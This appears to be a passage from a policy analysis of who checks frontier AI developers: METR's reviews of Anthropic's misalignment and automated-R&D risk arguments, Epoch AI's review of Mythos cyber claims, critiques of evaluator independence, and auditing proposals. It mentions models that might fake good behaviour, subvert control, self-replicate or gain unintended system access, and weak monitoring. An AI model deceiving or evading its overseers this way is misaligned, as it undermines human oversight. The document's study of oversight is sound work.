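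*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of that section's argument. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version, which contains material missing from the public one, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They judged whether the evidence supported the conclusion and did not test the models again. Because METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

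METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

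The doubt about the methods is serious because a finding of "low risk" means little if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that assessors report "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If they also report "low" in 70% of cases where the risk is high, a "low" finding reduces the chance of high risk only from 10% to 7.6%. If they make that mistake in just 10% of high-risk cases, the same finding reduces the chance to 1.2%.

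METR's agreement is also a poor basis for trusting the next model, because it rests mostly on the argument from weakness and METR's later work suggests that Anthropic's models are getting stronger quickly. From mid-August to late October, METR analysed internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani quote its finding that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023. METR confidently ruled out growth in training computation as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. But the team disagreed on some points, and the acceleration may not extend to messier work that is hard to grade.

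### Reviewing an argument and scoring a model

AISI scored Mythos Preview on its simulated network takeover. The result did not depend on Anthropic's reasoning, and another tester with the same test environment and version of the model could try to reproduce it. Someone reviewing a developer's whole argument instead judges whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, including evidence about monitoring and staff that no test of the model would produce.

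A review can expose mistakes that a score would not. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

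METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Without that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator who recorded only METR's agreement would not know that Anthropic's own argument did not support the conclusion, and might accept a similar argument for a stronger model.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again treated the level of risk and the crossing of a warning threshold as separate questions. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is supposed to prompt action before the risk becomes high.

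Reviewers, unlike testers, may never learn of a test that went badly if they see only what the developer chose to include. For a decision about a leading model, a government would want someone to rerun the most important tests and someone to check the reasoning based on them.

### Epoch AI's review of Mythos from public evidence

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses public evidence to examine Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. It divides the claim into one about finding flaws in software and one about writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that take advantage of a known flaw.

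Most cyber benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen of them into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch AI, some people had seen little difference between the two models because they relied on tests of an early, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview, or on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

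The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that money. In curl, a heavily audited software library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but earlier models had been good at it too. Its practical advantage may be fewer false alarms overall, which saves people time.

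Anyone can check most of this work, and no developer could veto it. But Epoch AI could use only what others had published. It left out Mythos Preview's success on "Cooling Tower" because UK AISI had not reported the model's average number of steps. Many other scores came from developers' own documents, and Epoch AI could not confirm how one security company had run its benchmark. The review also appeared nine weeks after Mythos Preview, when Mythos 5 was already out.

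This method suits claims about capability because many capability scores are published. Developers publish much less about how their models behave in internal use or how often their monitoring fails, so an outsider using it could check very few claims about control.

### A critic and a defender

The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank cannot expel its supervisor, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

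Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The free tokens it receives would cost millions of dollars to buy. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation METR grew out of. It also funded a RAND programme that recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but concedes this is impossible to prove.

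METR's small size is another problem, since it has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks Anthropic should expand the team as its models become more capable.

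Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the arrangement after METR's November assessment. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions, and that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and draw attention to problems. He accepted that the heavy redactions make METR's work harder to check. But publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help competitors do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was warning about.

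Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its recent reviews. Those reviews count against the idea that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticise it, because in them METR called the company's main safety argument far from adequate. The objection about power remains, because Anthropic had no obligation to change anything after reading them.

McCandlish has a good reason for keeping some evidence from the public, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everyone except METR. Government staff with security clearances could read it in a secure facility without giving competitors a guide.

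### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

| | State bodies | Source | Independent evaluators | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | The European Commission can demand access and order a recall; the US centre cannot restrict a model | Lawfare, Atlantic Council | None, and a developer can end the arrangement | Gyges |
| Classified knowledge | Specialists from other agencies can join US tests, some in classified facilities | NIST | Cannot check the NSA's classified standard | Federation of American Scientists |
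| Technical access | US testers often get models with weakened safeguards or none | NIST | METR's team has nearly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | 春夏冬 |
| Staff and money | $10 million a year for the US centre, roughly $80 million for UK AISI | Associated Press | METR has about 35 staff and lives on donations | Gyges, Chan and Huamani |
| Freedom to publish | UK AISI publishes selected results; the US centre stopped publishing research in 2026 | AISI, Associated Press | METR can publish its verdicts, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for one | METR |
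| Dependence on developers | Anthropic could withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI | Ticong | METR relies on developers for access and tokens | Chan and Huamani |
| Political pressure | Former officials say US testers had to report informally to a White House office | Associated Press | Pressure is likelier to come from social and financial ties to developers | Gyges |
| Attention to control | The US centre concentrates on misuse; UK AISI also tests for self-replication | NIST, UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report | Apollo is assessing whether OpenAI's models could subvert control | thezvi |

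Governments could help independent evaluators most by handling classified material and passing laws, while METR and Apollo could contribute their skill in examining a developer's argument about control. But in the United States and Britain, both groups need the developer's permission to see an unreleased model, and a company could still refuse them if they only pooled their work.

### Proposals to combine them

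The White House Accord on Super Intelligence asks companies to arrange their own outside scrutiny. President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, and has controls to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems.
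2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

The first layer addresses control more directly than Executive Order 14409 does, because it covers what a model might do on its own. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore a damning audit and then look for a more lenient auditor.

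Supporters can reply that the Accord produced results while Congress was still debating. OpenAI signed four agreements seven weeks later and presented them as a way of keeping its commitments. Anthropic's example is weaker evidence, since it had promised to embed evaluators before it signed the Accord. The Accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

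A government that wanted assessors less dependent on the industry could use federally funded research centres, which the Federation of American Scientists has proposed as reviewers of the NSA's standards. If the centres also assessed developers' safety arguments, their cleared staff could examine evidence like the material Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The main difficulty is that the centres depend on the Defense Department, which may want to use the same models. Congress could reduce that dependence by funding the assessments through another department and requiring an unclassified summary of each one. The centres would probably also need to borrow specialists from organisations such as METR, because people can work on military systems for years without learning to recognise a model that is faking good behaviour.

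Licensing private auditors would keep evaluation outside government but let officials decide who is qualified to do it. The FRONTIER Act would do this through verification organisations. Illinois already requires safety audits, and California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors.

A licence does not remove the conflict of interest if the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling.

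Regulators can weaken that incentive by choosing the auditor themselves. In a field experiment published in 2013, economists working with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully than auditors the factories had hired, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI regulator could adopt the same rules, but it would have far fewer auditors to choose from. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have both already used METR.
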